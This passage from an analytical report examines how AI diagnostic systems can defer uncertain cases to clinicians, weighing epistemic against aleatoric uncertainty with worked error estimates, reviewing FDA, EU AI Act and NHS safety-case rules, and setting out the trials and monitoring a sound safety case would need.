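A rule based on epistemic uncertainty alone can leave cases of high aleatoric uncertainty to the model, even though a clinician could often settle them with a further test. Suppose 1,000 of the 8,000 accepted patients have high aleatoric uncertainty, like the man with chest pain, and account for 200 of the 320 errors. If giving them all a coronary scan reduced their errors to 50, total errors would fall from 620 to 470.

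The argument would be stronger if the system flagged both groups, then sent the 1,000 aleatoric cases for a scan and the 2,000 epistemic ones to a specialist. A total uncertainty score might flag the same 3,000 patients, but it would not show who needs a scan and who needs a specialist. Giving every patient both would take 3,000 scans and 3,000 consultations.

The labels don't have to be perfect. Suppose a patient who gets the wrong step is no better or worse off than with the model's answer. If the system mislabels a share m of both groups, the total number of errors is

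470 + 330m.

With 30% of patients mislabelled, this gives 569 errors, still fewer than 620. But clinicians also use their own judgment to choose between tests and specialists. If they would choose the right step for 80% of these patients from a total score alone, there would be 536 errors, and following the labels would add to them. The sixth premise therefore depends on whether the labels improve on clinicians' own choices, and nobody has yet shown that they do in real diagnostic systems.

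The calculation also assumes that the wrong step does no harm. If the system labels its uncertainty about an unfamiliar disease as aleatoric, the patient may have a needless scan and reach the specialist a week late. Labeling the cause of uncertainty also does not identify which diagnosis is in doubt, a gap that Toure and Stephens set out to fill.

LaRocco and colleagues give two further reasons to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The first is liability. After a bad outcome, responsibility more plausibly rests with the developer if the uncertainty was epistemic, and with the clinician who made the final call if it was aleatoric. The second is monitoring, because a hospital that tracks only total uncertainty cannot distinguish a deteriorating model from a run of difficult cases. Both uses would be valuable, but they require an estimate of each kind of uncertainty that responds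 to its own cause, and current methods do not reliably provide this.

### What regulators ask for

American, European and British rules emphasise human oversight and risk management, but none of the provisions described here requires a diagnostic system to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. According to LaRocco and colleagues, the draft assumes that a human interprets the output and makes the final clinical decision, and it relies on documents such as summaries of overall accuracy and subgroup results. They criticise it for not requiring a calibrated confidence for each prediction. In January 2026, new FDA guidance clarified which decision-support software counts as a medical device and placed autonomous agents under FDA regulation. A system that diagnoses 8,000 of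 10,000 patients without a clinician is hard to reconcile with the 2025 draft's assumption that a human makes each decision.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 14 does not specify how to measure uncertainty or when the system should abstain. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In the European Commission's original proposal, the later date applied to AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices.

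In England, the National Health Service (NHS) has used safety cases for health software since 2009. The NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that a standard called DCB0129 requires manufacturers to keep a log of hazards and write a clinical safety case report, which a clinical safety officer reviews. A companion standard, DCB0160, requires each organisation that uses the product to assess the risks in its own setting. This division suits deferral well because a manufacturer can test whether its score finds errors, but only the hospital can find out how its own clinicians handle deferred cases and how long patients wait.

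NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that the current 2018 versions do not adequately address the risks of AI. Health bodies currently have a legal duty to "have regard to" these standards. Newer laws allow a stricter duty to comply, which could extend to suppliers, and NHS England expects future revisions to use these powers. A consultation on the revision closed on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management*.

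Compliance with even the existing standards is poor. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. Where the organisations supplied the relevant data, 17.3% of digital products in use had safety cases under both standards, and 70.1% had no documented assurance. These figures cover all kinds of health software, not just AI, but they suggest that requiring a safety case does little unless someone checks that one exists.

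### The evidence a sound case would need

The developer should first test the finished system on patients from a later period and from another hospital, and with some of the usual data missing, as Bakumenko and colleagues recommend. The results should include error rates for accepted and deferred cases in each important patient group, with missed cases and false alarms counted separately.

The hospital can then run the system in the background while clinicians continue to diagnose every patient, which Hawkins and colleagues call a shadow deployment. If follow-up establishes the true diagnoses, the hospital can compare the model's errors with the clinicians' on the same patients. However, a small pilot can leave the benefit of deferring very uncertain. For example, suppose a pilot includes 200 patients whom the system would have deferred, and the model misdiagnoses 48 of them and the clinicians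 30. If the two make errors independently, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in error rates is about 1 to 17 percentage points. Deferring 2,000 such patients could therefore prevent anywhere from about 30 to 330 errors.

Clinicians do not see the model's deferrals in a shadow deployment, so studying how they respond requires a trial in live care. Ideally, the trial would randomly assign patients or clinics to ordinary care, deferral based on total uncertainty, or deferral that also states the source of the uncertainty. It should measure missed diagnoses, treatment delays and harm to patients, because a count of correct diagnoses would not reveal the effects of waiting.

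Once the system is in use, clinicians need to check a random sample of the cases it answered alone. In a sample of 400 such cases, a 4% error rate would produce about 16 errors and a 7% rate about 28, so reviewers would probably notice an increase of that size. But only about 42 of the 400 would come from the minority in the earlier example, so the hospital should sample such groups more heavily. Random sampling can also miss rare, serious errors. Even if reviewers found no missed heart attacks in 400 cases, the true rate could be as high as about 0.75%, or 60 among 8,000 patients. To detect these, the hospital has to follow all patients whose cases the system answered alone through later admissions and death records.

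| What to monitor | What a change could mean |
|---|---|
| Share of patients deferred, by group | New equipment or unfamiliar patients |
| Waiting time for deferred patients, by group | Too few clinicians, or a threshold set too low |
| Clinicians' errors on deferred cases | Declining skill, new staff or misunderstood messages |
| Errors in a random sample of accepted cases | Confident errors or a change in practice |
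| Later admissions and deaths among accepted patients | Missed disease |

The safety case should also state in advance what result would trigger a response and who has the authority to act. The usual response to rising errors is to defer more patients to clinicians, which works only if the clinicians have time to see them. If they don't, the hospital needs a way to return to ordinary care without the system, and enough staff who still know how to provide it.
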